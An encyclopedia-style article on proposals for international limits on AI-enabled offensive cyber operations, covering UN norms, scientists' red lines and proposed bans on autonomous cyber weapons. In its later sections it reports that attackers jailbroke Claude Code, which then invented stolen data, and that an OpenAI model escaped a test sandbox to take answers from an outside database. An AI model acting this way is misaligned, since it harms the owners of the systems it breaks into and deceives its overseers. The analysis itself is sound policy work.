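# Proposals to restrict AI-enabled offensive cyber capability by international agreement

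## Cyber operations, AI agents and the kinds of limit states can agree on

Under proposals to restrict AI-enabled offensive cyber capability, governments, and in some versions AI companies, would agree to limit the use of AI to break into computer systems. Scientists, campaigners, former officials and some governments have made such proposals. Some proposals would ban software that picks and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack. Others would control who can obtain the most capable AI models, or commit states not to use AI to attack hospitals and power grids. Critics would rather put the money and diplomatic effort into defence.

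### The stages of a cyber operation

A cyber operation is an action, usually by or for a state, that enters, spies on, alters or disables a computer system without its owner's consent. Most operations pass through four stages, which an operation against a city's water company can illustrate.

The attackers first look for a way in. They list the company's internet-facing machines, work out what software each one runs, and look up the names of staff. The weakness they find may be a vulnerability, which is a software flaw that lets someone do what the owner did not intend, or an employee who will type a password into a fake login page. A vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about is called a zero-day, and no patch exists for it.

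Next the attackers gain access, either by using an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, or by sending the employee a convincing email. They now control one machine, often an unimportant one such as a laptop in the accounts department. Moving through the network from there can take much longer. They collect passwords, learn which machines accept commands from which others, and work towards the computers that run the pumps, all without setting off an alarm. The operation takes effect only after they reach those computers.

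That last stage separates espionage, disruption and crime. Spies copy the company's plans and leave everything running. A state bent on disruption stops the pumps or wipes the control software. Criminals use ransomware to scramble the billing records, then demand that the company pay to have them restored. The earlier stages look much the same in all three cases, so a defender who catches an intruder halfway often cannot tell what the intruder came for. A state can also plant destructive software in peacetime and leave it dormant until a war. *UN Norms*, an essay from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, suggests a pledge not to do this. At a UN meeting in July 2026, delegates said the lines between state operations, criminal groups and politically motivated hackers were blurring, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a set of meeting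 summaries from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

Diplomats treat espionage, crime and disruption very differently. According to RUSI, espionage is accepted in law and state practice, and UN negotiators routinely leave it off the agenda. A different UN body handles crime. That leaves disruption, which negotiators have addressed only in general terms.

### What an AI agent changes

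An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal through many steps without a person directing each one. Older attack software follows a script, while an agent chooses each step based on the result of the last. According to *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), this turns scouting, finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits and attacking into a cycle that the software can repeat.

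AI agents most directly change how much skilled labour an attack needs. A shortage of skilled people has limited how many networks anyone could attack at once. Agents can now give operational support to attacks that would otherwise need a team, and *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* documents cases of this from 2025. Agents also speed up attacks. A defender who once had days between the first break-in and the damage may now have far less time, which puts pressure on defenders to automate their own response. That would leave no time for anyone to weigh the political consequences of hitting back.

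Csernatoni and Pawlak illustrate the scale of AI agent use with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. It soon had more than 1.5 million agent accounts belonging to about 17,000 people, or close to ninety agents each. An investigator who traces an intrusion to one such agent still has to find the person behind it and establish what that person asked it to do.

The least familiar change is that agents can take actions no person ordered. Whoever runs an agent sets a goal and lets the agent choose how to reach it. If the quickest way is to break into someone else's computer, the agent may do so without being told to. Diplomats and lawyers both look for the person who gave the order, and here there may not be one.

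These questions became urgent in 2026 because developers and governments had to act on them. In April Anthropic, an American AI company, announced that it would not make its frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) Claude Mythos Preview generally available, citing the model's ability to find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Britain's AI Security Institute found that it was the first model to complete a thirty-two-step simulated intrusion, though it struggled against a hardened, actively defended network. By early July, Csernatoni and Pawlak report, a US export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend access to two later models for all foreign nationals, which in effect ended access for every customer. Neither Anthropic nor the US government had an international rule to guide these decisions.

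### Four things a rule can attach to

Two proposals to "ban AI cyberattacks" can regulate quite different things, because a rule can apply to a capability, a transfer, a use or a behaviour.

| The rule attaches to | What it limits | An example | What someone would have to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | What a system can do | No developer releases a model that can carry out a whole intrusion unaided | Test results before release |
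| Transfer | Who gets the system | No sale of the model, or of access to it, outside an approved list | Licences, customer records, security of the stored model |
| Use | What a state does with it | No state attacks another's water supply, with AI or without | Who carried out an attack |
| Behaviour | What the system does unprompted | No agent attacks a target that no person chose | Records of the agent's actions, and tests of whether it keeps within its orders |

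The kind of limit states choose determines whom it restricts. A capability rule takes effect earliest and applies to everybody, including defenders who want the same skill to find and repair flaws in their own systems. A transfer rule lets the present holders keep what they have. It also depends on preventing the system from spreading, which is hard when the system is a file. Anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run and alter the model.

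A use rule lets states build any capability and holds them accountable only for how they use it. This makes it the easiest kind of limit for a military power to accept, but its strength depends on the victim's ability to show who was responsible for an attack. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) cautions that tracing an operation to a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state.

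Behaviour rules have a precedent in the talks on autonomous weapons, systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention once someone has activated them. In the SIPRI Yearbook chapter *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) describe a dispute over whether the definition should include the word "identify". India, Japan and Singapore want it to cover only weapons that perform all three functions. New Zealand, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and most others answer that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra word would narrow the scope too far. The choice of definition would affect which weapons a future instrument excludes. Negotiators on cyber agents would face the same problem when they tried to define when a program has "chosen" a target.

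Some texts mix the four kinds of limit. In 2025 UN member states proposed steps to keep the development, purchase, transfer, export and use of commercial intrusion tools within international law. The proposal covers both transfer and use but bans no tool.

### The forms an agreement can take

A political declaration is a statement of intent by leaders that needs no ratification and has no legal force. In 2015 the United States and China pledged not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage, and the leaders of the G20 economies endorsed similar words. According to RUSI, the US-China pledge collapsed within months. Both governments considered spying on companies for national security legitimate, but China counted building up its own technology base as part of national security and the United States did not. A declaration against "offensive" AI could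 fail in the same way because each signatory could define "offensive" differently.

Voluntary norms are standing expectations about how states should behave. Breaking one has no legal consequence, but the norms give other governments an agreed standard for judging a state's actions and intentions.

A treaty binds the states that ratify it and can include definitions, inspections and complaint procedures, but it is slow to negotiate. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the 1981 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade, in a group that works by consensus, and the group's mandate for 2024–26 left open whether the result should be legally binding. Supporters of the treaties on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) negotiated them outside the UN, which Bruun and colleagues note is a way around a blocked forum, but the United States, Russia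 and China joined neither treaty.

Under coordinated export control, several governments agree on a list of goods, and each uses its national law to license or refuse exports by companies under its jurisdiction. About forty states do this for arms and dual-use goods (goods with both harmless and harmful uses) through the Wassenaar Arrangement. These controls restrict companies more than armies, and countries outside the arrangement have no say in the list. The American directive on Anthropic's models was an export control that was not coordinated with other governments.

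A notification channel consists of named officials whom other governments can reach when something goes wrong, and by itself it limits nothing. The UN opened a global directory of such contacts in May 2024, and its secretariat tests the directory every six months. Cold War agreements went further by having armies announce large movements in advance. RUSI objects to copying that approach because cyber operations depend on surprise and nobody will announce one, and this objection is hard to answer. A channel can still help after an operation. It is arguably more useful for agents that act without orders than it was for ordinary spying, because a government whose agent has strayed into a foreign network has a reason to admit it before the victim takes the intrusion for an attack.

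### What already binds or guides states

UN member states agree that international law applies to what they do with computers. In the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), which closed a four-year negotiation open to all members, they reaffirmed the UN Charter's ban on the threat or use of force, the duty to settle disputes peacefully and the rule against intervening in another state's internal affairs. They added that an operation that falls short of force may still violate sovereignty or the rule on intervention, depending on the circumstances. In armed conflict, the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction (the duty to tell military targets from civilian ones) also apply. What counts as force in cyberspace remains undefined, and major states prefer to decide this for themselves. All of these rules govern conduct, and building an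 exploit, or training a model that can write one, does not break them.

Alongside the law stand eleven voluntary norms, which experts from twenty states, among them the United States, Russia and China, agreed in 2015. Three of them tell states what they should not do:

- knowingly allow their territory to serve for internationally wrongful acts by computer;
- conduct or knowingly support activity, contrary to their legal obligations, that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs its service to the public;
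- harm another state's authorised computer emergency response teams, or use their own for malicious activity.

Under the others, states should cooperate on security, weigh all the relevant information after an incident, help each other against crime and terrorism, and respect human rights online. They should protect their own critical infrastructure and answer requests for help from states whose critical infrastructure is attacked. They should also secure supply chains, seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools, and encourage people to report vulnerabilities responsibly.

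Of the four kinds of rule, the norms cover use fairly well but address transfer in only half a sentence. None of them limits capability, although the same experts noted that a number of states were developing military cyber capabilities. The experts also wrote that norms do not prohibit anything international law otherwise permits, and states repeated this in 2025, so the norms cannot ban a lawful tool.

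The larger gap concerns the behaviour of AI agents. The norms predate today's AI, and their prohibitions depend on the words "knowingly" and "intentionally". If an agent damages a hospital network while pursuing an unrelated goal, its government can truthfully say that nobody intended the damage. The norm on territory comes closest to covering such a case, because a government knows about an attack from a data centre within its borders once the victim has reported it. It is less clear whether the government must then act. The 2015 text says only "should", while CircleID's March 2026 article *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* treats the duty as binding customary law and says that no one has ever applied it, even to the large online-fraud compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos.

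The working group's successor is the permanent Global Mechanism on developments in the field of ICTs (information and communications technologies) in the context of international security, which the General Assembly endorsed in resolution 80/16. It meets for two weeks a year, one in plenary and one in thematic groups. It decides by consensus and holds a review conference every five years. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, its 2026 calendar included an organisational session in March, a first plenary on 20–24 July and thematic meetings on 7–11 December. One thematic group covers emerging threats and the effect of new technology on critical infrastructure, and the other covers the skills and institutions that states need to protect that infrastructure.

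AI is a small part of this agenda. In 2025 states noted that AI models had lowered the barriers to malicious activity, and they recommended further discussion. According to UNIDIR's summary of the July 2026 plenary, speakers called AI a force multiplier that automates the discovery of vulnerabilities, and some participants asked that the work not duplicate other UN talks on governing AI. Bruun and colleagues judged that those other talks remained largely exploratory in 2025. Each forum could easily leave AI-enabled hacking to the other.

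Another difficulty is technical knowledge, since any rule about what an AI system may do needs input from people who build and test such systems. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that states kept 50 of 92 applicant organisations out of the new body, 43 of them after Russian objections. One state's objection is enough to exclude an applicant. The Moscow newspaper Kommersant reports in *Всемирный механизм в действии* ("The Global Mechanism in action") that European governments also turned away some Russian organisations.

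No treaty limits states' possession of offensive cyber tools. Russia proposed a binding agreement on cybersecurity in 1998. The 2025 report mentions new binding obligations only as a future possibility, "if appropriate". Kommersant reported that Russia and several other states again asked for binding rules at the July 2026 plenary, while most Western states, led by the United States, held to voluntary ones. UNIDIR (2026), on a page updated on 1 December, still describes the Global Mechanism as a forum for discussions. The one partial exception is in criminal law, where the Council of Europe's Cybercrime Convention of 2001 and the UN's convention of December 2024 both provide for making it an offence to hold attack software with intent to commit a cybercrime. Neither convention restricts what a government's own army or intelligence service may hold.

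## The scientists' case for international red lines

No rule that states have accepted so far limits the capabilities of AI systems. The best-known proposals to change that came from computer scientists, who asked governments for red lines, meaning limits that states or developers agree never to cross.

### From Oxford to the United Nations

The proposals grew out of Track II talks, in which scientists, former officials and other private individuals from different countries meet alongside official diplomacy. Four researchers began one such series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), in Oxford in October 2023. They were Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing; Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Yao and Bengio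 had both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

The group wrote its red lines in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024. The Beijing Academy of AI co-hosted the meeting, and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing laureate, took part. On the second day the scientists presented the lines to senior Chinese officials. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an account by FAR.AI, the research organisation whose project hosted the meeting, but this did not commit them to anything.

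In Venice that September, the participants worked on ways to enforce the Beijing lines, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). At a fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese and foreign scientists signed a "Shanghai Consensus" that again called for red lines, along with research on AI that is safe by design, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*.

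The fifth dialogue, at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, concentrated on AI-enabled attacks. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories warned that within a year non-state actors with minimal technical capacity would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states now have. They asked governments to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on frontier models and build capacity to evaluate them. Two years earlier the group had worried mainly about what AI systems might do on their own, but in London it gave at least as much attention to their use by criminals.

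The idea became a public campaign in September 2025, when two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly. Its signatories urged governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 200 people signed at the start, and the list later passed 300. The signatories include Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang, as well as Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua, and Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia also signed, as did Ahmet Üzümcü, who once ran the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. Signatories from the industry include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief information security officer,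 Jason Clinton, and the Chinese developer Z.ai as an organisation.

### The wording and the enforcement plan

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Beijing text, sets out five red lines. One bars any AI system that can "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Another holds that no system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", which covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability as well as exact copies. The remaining three concern power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, and deception. The other four depend on the line on deception, because no test of them would work on a system that could consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its abilities.

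These are capability rules, so they cover a system that could carry out a damaging attack unaided, even if nobody ever orders one, but not a tool that only helps a human intruder work faster.

The scientists' plan for enforcement has several parts:

- **Registration.** Each government would register AI models and training runs above a threshold of computing power or capability, so that it knows which advanced systems exist within its borders and can stop the distribution of dangerous ones.
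- **Market access.** National regulators would adopt matching requirements, and an international audit would judge whether each country's rules meet the common standard. Access to global markets would depend on passing.
- **Burden of proof.** Developers would have to show that their systems will not cross the lines, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

The scientists also asked developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Venice they applied the burden of proof to development as well as release. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, developers would have to satisfy their domestic authorities on both development and release.

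The market-access condition is the plan's main source of pressure. It works on companies that want foreign customers but does little to an intelligence service that trains its own attack system and never sells it. The burden of proof is also harder to meet than it looks. A tester can prove that a model can break into a network by watching it do so, but a failed attempt may mean only that the tester gave the model poor tools or instructions.

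Organisers of the Global Call endorse no particular line, leaving the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats, but their page gives examples. On cyber, it suggests prohibiting "the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". At a minimum, this would cover mass password-phishing attacks that a novice could run with AI, autonomous attacks on well-defended critical infrastructure from first break-in to final damage, and the discovery and use of zero-days faster than defenders can patch them. On self-replication, the example would forbid developing or deploying systems capable of "replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization".

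The cyber example is looser than the Beijing line in that it covers only "uncontrolled release", so a developer could build such an agent and give it to a few approved users. The replication example has no such allowance.

### How the argument runs

The scientists first argue that rival governments share a danger. If a small criminal group can soon carry out cyberattacks that once required a state's hackers, American and Chinese power grids are both exposed, and neither government gains from the change. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* organisers argue more generally that rival governments have a common interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders.

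Shared exposure to AI-enabled criminals is a good reason to keep the strongest systems out of criminal hands. It is a weaker reason for states to give up those systems themselves, because a government can fear such criminals and still want the same capability for its own intelligence service.

In Beijing the scientists asked for ways to test compliance before there was any meaningful risk of a system crossing the lines. The Global Call's organisers argue that each year of delay leaves less room for action, both technically and politically. They cite a 2024 Google DeepMind safety evaluation in which experts forecast when AI systems would be able to replicate and spread across the internet unaided. The forecasters thought this possible as early as late 2025, with a median of 2027. States give up less if they renounce a capability before they have it. An early agreement is also easier to carry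 out, since nobody can recall model weights once copies circulate.

This reasoning implies that the red line on cyber capability is already overdue. By April 2026 Anthropic was holding back a model because of its skill with zero-day vulnerabilities. Existing systems may have crossed the Beijing line, depending on how one interprets "autonomously" and "serious". The timing argument is stronger for self-replication.

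The scientists also want the prohibitions narrow enough for rivals to accept. The Global Call's organisers describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree, leaving the rest of AI development free. Their best example is the 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese leaders that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. But neither leader had much to gain from letting software launch missiles, whereas major powers carry out cyber operations all the time and would find an agent that could do the work of a skilled team very useful. The line on self-replication resembles the nuclear case more closely. A government would be harmed by losing control of its own self-replicating agent, so it has some reason to keep to the line even if its rival does not.

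The scientists' final argument is precedent. The Beijing signatories recalled that scientific and governmental coordination helped to avert thermonuclear catastrophe "in the depths of the Cold War". The campaign cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970, the Biological Weapons Convention, in force from 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 as proof that hostile blocs can agree on binding limits. Under the chemical weapons treaty, inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared agents. These cases show that distrust alone does not prevent agreement. They are less helpful on enforcement, because a cyber-capable model is a file that its owner can copy in secret, unlike a stockpile of nerve agent, which inspectors can weigh and burn.

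### What the Athens Roundtable concluded on cyber

The Future Society raised the question of red lines at the Athens Roundtable, a recurring meeting on AI and the rule of law, in London on 4 December 2025. Seventy-six experts from sixteen countries, including some from governments, national AI safety institutes and frontier AI companies, discussed it in private. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, The Future Society's synthesis of the discussion, presents the red lines as ideas that gathered notable support without full consensus.

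Participants considered several cyber risks unacceptable, including AI that finds and exploits zero-days faster than defenders can respond, and covert cooperation between AI systems through steganography, which hides messages inside ordinary-looking output. They also worried that a single compromised model with access to an organisation's data could expose much of it.

The lines they discussed do not fully match that list. One would ban deploying models capable of steganographic communication, and the other would keep sensitive datasets and infrastructure disconnected from frontier models that have not passed a rigorous security audit. Neither forbids an AI-run attack. The second restricts the potential victims of such an attack, and a government could impose it on its own ministries and utilities without consulting any other country. In a separate discussion of critical infrastructure, participants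 proposed that AI should be able to recommend actions there but never carry them out without human involvement.

Participants broadly agreed that waiting for an ambitious treaty was a mistake, because governments worried about competitiveness would probably avoid binding international limits. They preferred to write the safeguards into public purchasing, financing terms and sector-specific rules, and to draft model laws that countries could adapt. They strongly agreed on compulsory evaluation by independent testers before release, and wanted developers to lodge tamper-proof records of training runs and capabilities. Many thought the red lines would remain symbolic without technical verification. Less than three months after the campaign for a binding agreement began, experts invited by one of its two managing organisations preferred a slower route.

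### Objections and the campaign's replies

Complaints about vagueness go back at least to the Venice statement. In *Leading AI Scientists Warn AI Could Escape Control at Any Moment*, Al-Sibai wrote that it proposed many responses to the risks but was "relatively vague" about the risks themselves. The Global Call drew a similar comment at its launch, when *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, noted that the signatories did not specify the lines they wanted. The organisers answer that definitions must come out of negotiation, and their examples are much more precise than the Beijing text. The reply is fair, but leaving the definitions open helped to attract 300 signatures, and nobody knows how many of the signatories would accept the same definition of a forbidden cyber agent.

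A second difficulty is that no government signed. The politicians on the list are mostly former ministers and heads of state. The campaign says it has since engaged diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops in five countries. It also says the same six areas of concern, including offensive cyber capabilities, emerged "independently" at every workshop. That is weak evidence of convergence, since the participants were people willing to attend a workshop on red lines, and they agreed on topics but not on wording. The Mine Ban Treaty is a better answer to the lack of government signatories, because middle powers and campaigners concluded it without the largest military powers. But a cyber treaty modeled on it would leave out the states with the most capable attackers.

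Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late*, pointed out that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI had all signed earlier warnings about AI, but not this call for binding rules. Developers also kept building more capable systems during the campaign. The organisers respond that the companies have already set their own red lines. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to define thresholds of intolerable risk, and OpenAI's internal framework provides for a halt to development if a model reaches a critical level of cyber capability before adequate safeguards exist. The campaign would harmonise and strengthen such thresholds and make them binding. Negotiators can therefore start from text written by people who understand the systems. Until the thresholds are legally binding, though, each company can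 rewrite its own when a model approaches it.

The hardest objection is that rivals would sign and then cross the line in secret. Participants at the Athens Roundtable raised versions of it themselves. They expected governments to claim national-security exemptions, and they thought the fear of falling behind would make military limits exceptionally hard to enforce. In response, the campaign proposes an international verification body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, possibly building on the existing network of national AI safety institutes. Nobody has yet developed the methods this body would use. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the campaign cites as a precedent, has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining it.

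### The end-of-2026 deadline

The campaign's organisers had outlined a route to an agreement. Governments would endorse initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance would set out a fuller list in July. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing states would start them.

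In India the campaign held a workshop during the summit. The Global Dialogue drew more than 4,000 participants and representatives of 170 countries to Geneva, according to Donmez (2026) in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*. It will next meet in New York in 2027. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in the consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments cared more about gaining AI skills and institutions than about restricting anyone's systems.

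Political support grew in the autumn. In early September Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Twenty-two political leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Its supporters asked for compulsory testing before deployment and for UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The call came closest to the joint statement in the campaign's plan, and it answered the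 complaint that no serving leaders were involved. But it is not binding, names no thresholds and opens no negotiations.

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, again including Hinton and Bengio, made a narrower request, calling for an international body to oversee cyber-capable AI. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* lists the main elements as industry-wide containment standards, a registry of serious security incidents, and an initial period in which developers would keep frontier models physically disconnected from outside networks. The signatories did not ask developers to stop building such models. Their letter followed several incidents in which models under test had compromised outside systems. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures.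 The signatories partly agree. According to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, they described some of the incidents as an "irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that better isolation could have prevented. If LeCun is right, the incidents support containment standards but give little support to a ban on the capability.

By late November governments had not reached the agreement the campaign wanted. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a "principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Even if states meet his timetable, the framework could arrive nearly a year after the campaign's deadline. Guterres asked for principles and independent oversight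 and did not mention prohibitions.

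## The case for forbidding autonomous cyber weapons

The scientists' red lines would keep developers from building or releasing certain AI systems. A narrower proposal would restrict only how states use AI. They could keep their cyber forces and use AI to find flaws and write exploits, but a person would have to decide whom each operation attacks.

### Weapons made of code

An autonomous cyber weapon is software that chooses and attacks targets in computer networks without a human decision on each attack. The UN is discussing its physical counterparts, and ICT4Peace's *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems* (2025) reproduces the working definition that the Netherlands proposed for them. The definition covers a weapon that "selects and engages targets matching certain predefined criteria" without human intervention, after a person has decided to deploy it knowing that nobody can stop an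 attack once it has started.

Some old malware already fits this description. Stuxnet, the worm that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, was programmed to identify the machinery it was meant to sabotage. It spread to computers in several other countries but did its damage only where it found that machinery. AI agents fit the description less well. An agent that works out for itself which networks to break into does not follow predefined criteria, and an operator can often recall an agent that reports back. Read literally, the Dutch wording might therefore cover Stuxnet but not AI agents.

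*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (UNIDIR, 2017), which followed a 2015 expert meeting, argued that machine learning would affect offensive cyber operations as well as physical weapons. It added that the two could interact in ways that multiply complexity and create new vulnerabilities. An army that automates its drones, for example, gives hackers something new to take over. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), a volume Liivoja and Väljataga edited for NATO's cyber defence centre, used the wider word "capabilities" and included a chapter on autonomous defence. A ban has to use the narrower word "weapons", so its drafters have to say when a capability becomes a weapon.

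### A pact on critical infrastructure

The most specific proposal comes from Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon, researchers at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. In their Foreign Affairs essay *Cyberwar's New Frontier* (2026), they expect AI agents to run campaigns at the level of today's most capable states. They fear that such agents could lie dormant across critical sectors and then delete enough data to halt much of an economy. According to Lara Translate's summary of the essay, also titled *Cyberwar's New Frontier*, they want the United States and China to ban autonomous attacks on critical infrastructure and to agree on rules for reporting major incidents and on shared tools for managing a crisis.

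*Secure Power*, a 2020 Brookings study of China's electricity networks, suggested that the United States and China might promise restraint inside each other's grids, since both governments worried about their own. It argued that Washington could do this without giving up its strategy of confronting adversaries outside American networks.

A pact on autonomous attacks could close the gap that the word "intentionally" leaves in the 2015 norm on critical infrastructure. If sending an uncontrolled agent into another country's grid were itself a breach, a government could not excuse the damage by saying that nobody ordered it. The pact's coverage would depend on how it defined "attack", though. If it covered only damage, it would permit the preparation that Rosen and Kraprayoon fear, such as placing an agent in a power company's network before it damages anything.

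Other researchers at the institute doubt that a broader ban is possible. In Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, they call a blanket prohibition "unlikely to succeed" because the strategic incentives are too strong, and note that earlier attempts at cyber arms control gained little traction. They propose narrower measures than a ban on software that picks its own targets. States would promise to keep agents away from nuclear command systems and affirm that existing norms on infrastructure and civilian targets apply to agents. In the United States, senior officials would have to authorise high-risk operations on the basis of a written risk assessment, much as they do for covert action.

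### Why a person should decide

Hacking between rival states has rarely led to serious escalation, partly because, according to Just Security, people run the operations and can pause, redirect or abort them. AI agents would give people fewer chances to intervene and would make attacks on military systems more frequent. The most dangerous case is an intrusion that spreads into a network linked to nuclear command. The victim could interpret it as preparation for a first strike and have only minutes to decide whether to respond.

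Scholars disagreed about cyber escalation well before AI agents existed. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that the risk depends on geopolitical conditions, since cyber operations can release pressure in one situation and spark a conflict in another. If that is right, human decisions matter most during a crisis, when commanders will also be most tempted to bypass them.

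One argument for a ban is that autonomous cyber weapons could escape their operators' control, since simpler programs have already spread further than anyone planned. Rosen and Kraprayoon cite the Morris worm of 1988, which reached about a tenth of all computers then on the internet, and the 2017 NotPetya attack on Ukraine, attributed to Russia, which paralysed companies worldwide, some of them Russian. Those programs could not adapt when defenders responded. An agent designed to evade defences and keep going without support would be harder to shut down, whether it strayed because of a design flaw, an adversary's tampering or an unforeseen interaction with other agents. According to AI Central's *Agents Attack*, an OpenAI model undergoing a security evaluation in July 2026 broke out of its test environment and took the test's answers from the production database of Hugging Face, a company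 that hosts AI models and that nobody had chosen as a target.

The accountability problem with autonomous cyber weapons mainly concerns individuals. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are answerable for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent them. It is unclear how this applies when the subordinate is a program, a question that Tsagourias and Buchan examined in a 2020 article, *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*. States can less easily avoid responsibility, because international law holds them responsible for their armed forces even when those forces exceed their orders. It is harder to hold a government responsible when it uses contractors or hacker groups so that it can deny involvement.

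The remaining argument concerns the duty to tell military targets from civilian ones. The Red Cross fears that autonomous weapons cannot read the signals that separate a fighting soldier from one who is wounded or surrendering, as its legal adviser Georgia Haines explains in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*. Software attacking a network faces a different difficulty, because a hospital and a barracks may run the same programs, rent space from the same cloud provider and draw power from the same grid. ICT4Peace notes that some people in the debate think autonomy could improve compliance with the law of war, and Stuxnet's narrow trigger gives them some support. But Stuxnet's programmers needed detailed knowledge of the plant, and an agent sent into an unfamiliar network would have to acquire such knowledge as it went.

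Military planners may draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. In *The End of the Gray Zone*, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue that cyber operations have disappointed armies because human analysts can develop only so many targets and human teams can sustain only so many campaigns. They cite Maschmeyer's "subversive trilemma", in which an attacker who gains speed, intensity or control tends to lose some of the other two. They think AI could loosen these constraints and make cyber weapons strategic for the first time. They favour more aggressive offensive testing, along with compulsory resilience standards. Their affiliations include Dreadnode, a company that builds offensive cyber agents, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. If removing people is what makes the weapon effective, a military power that accepts a rule putting them back will give up some of that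 effectiveness.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed what Just Security calls the first known large-scale cyber campaign planned and carried out mainly by an AI system. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had tricked Claude Code, the company's programming agent, into ignoring its safeguards, connected it to their own tools and directed it at about thirty organisations, including technology firms, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. People intervened fewer than seven times, at critical decision points, according to TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*.

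Just Security reports that some outside researchers questioned how effective the campaign was, because Claude had invented some of the data and credentials it claimed to have taken, and that others noted the poor quality of the AI-written malware. The 80 to 90 percent figure also comes from the developer, and it measures the share of tasks rather than their difficulty, so the few steps left to people may have been the most important.

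What those people did matters more for the proposed rule than the percentage. The news site Claw Times reports that they mainly selected the targets and gave final authorisation. If so, the campaign would have complied with a ban on software that chooses its own targets. It was also espionage, which a pact on attacks against infrastructure would probably not cover.

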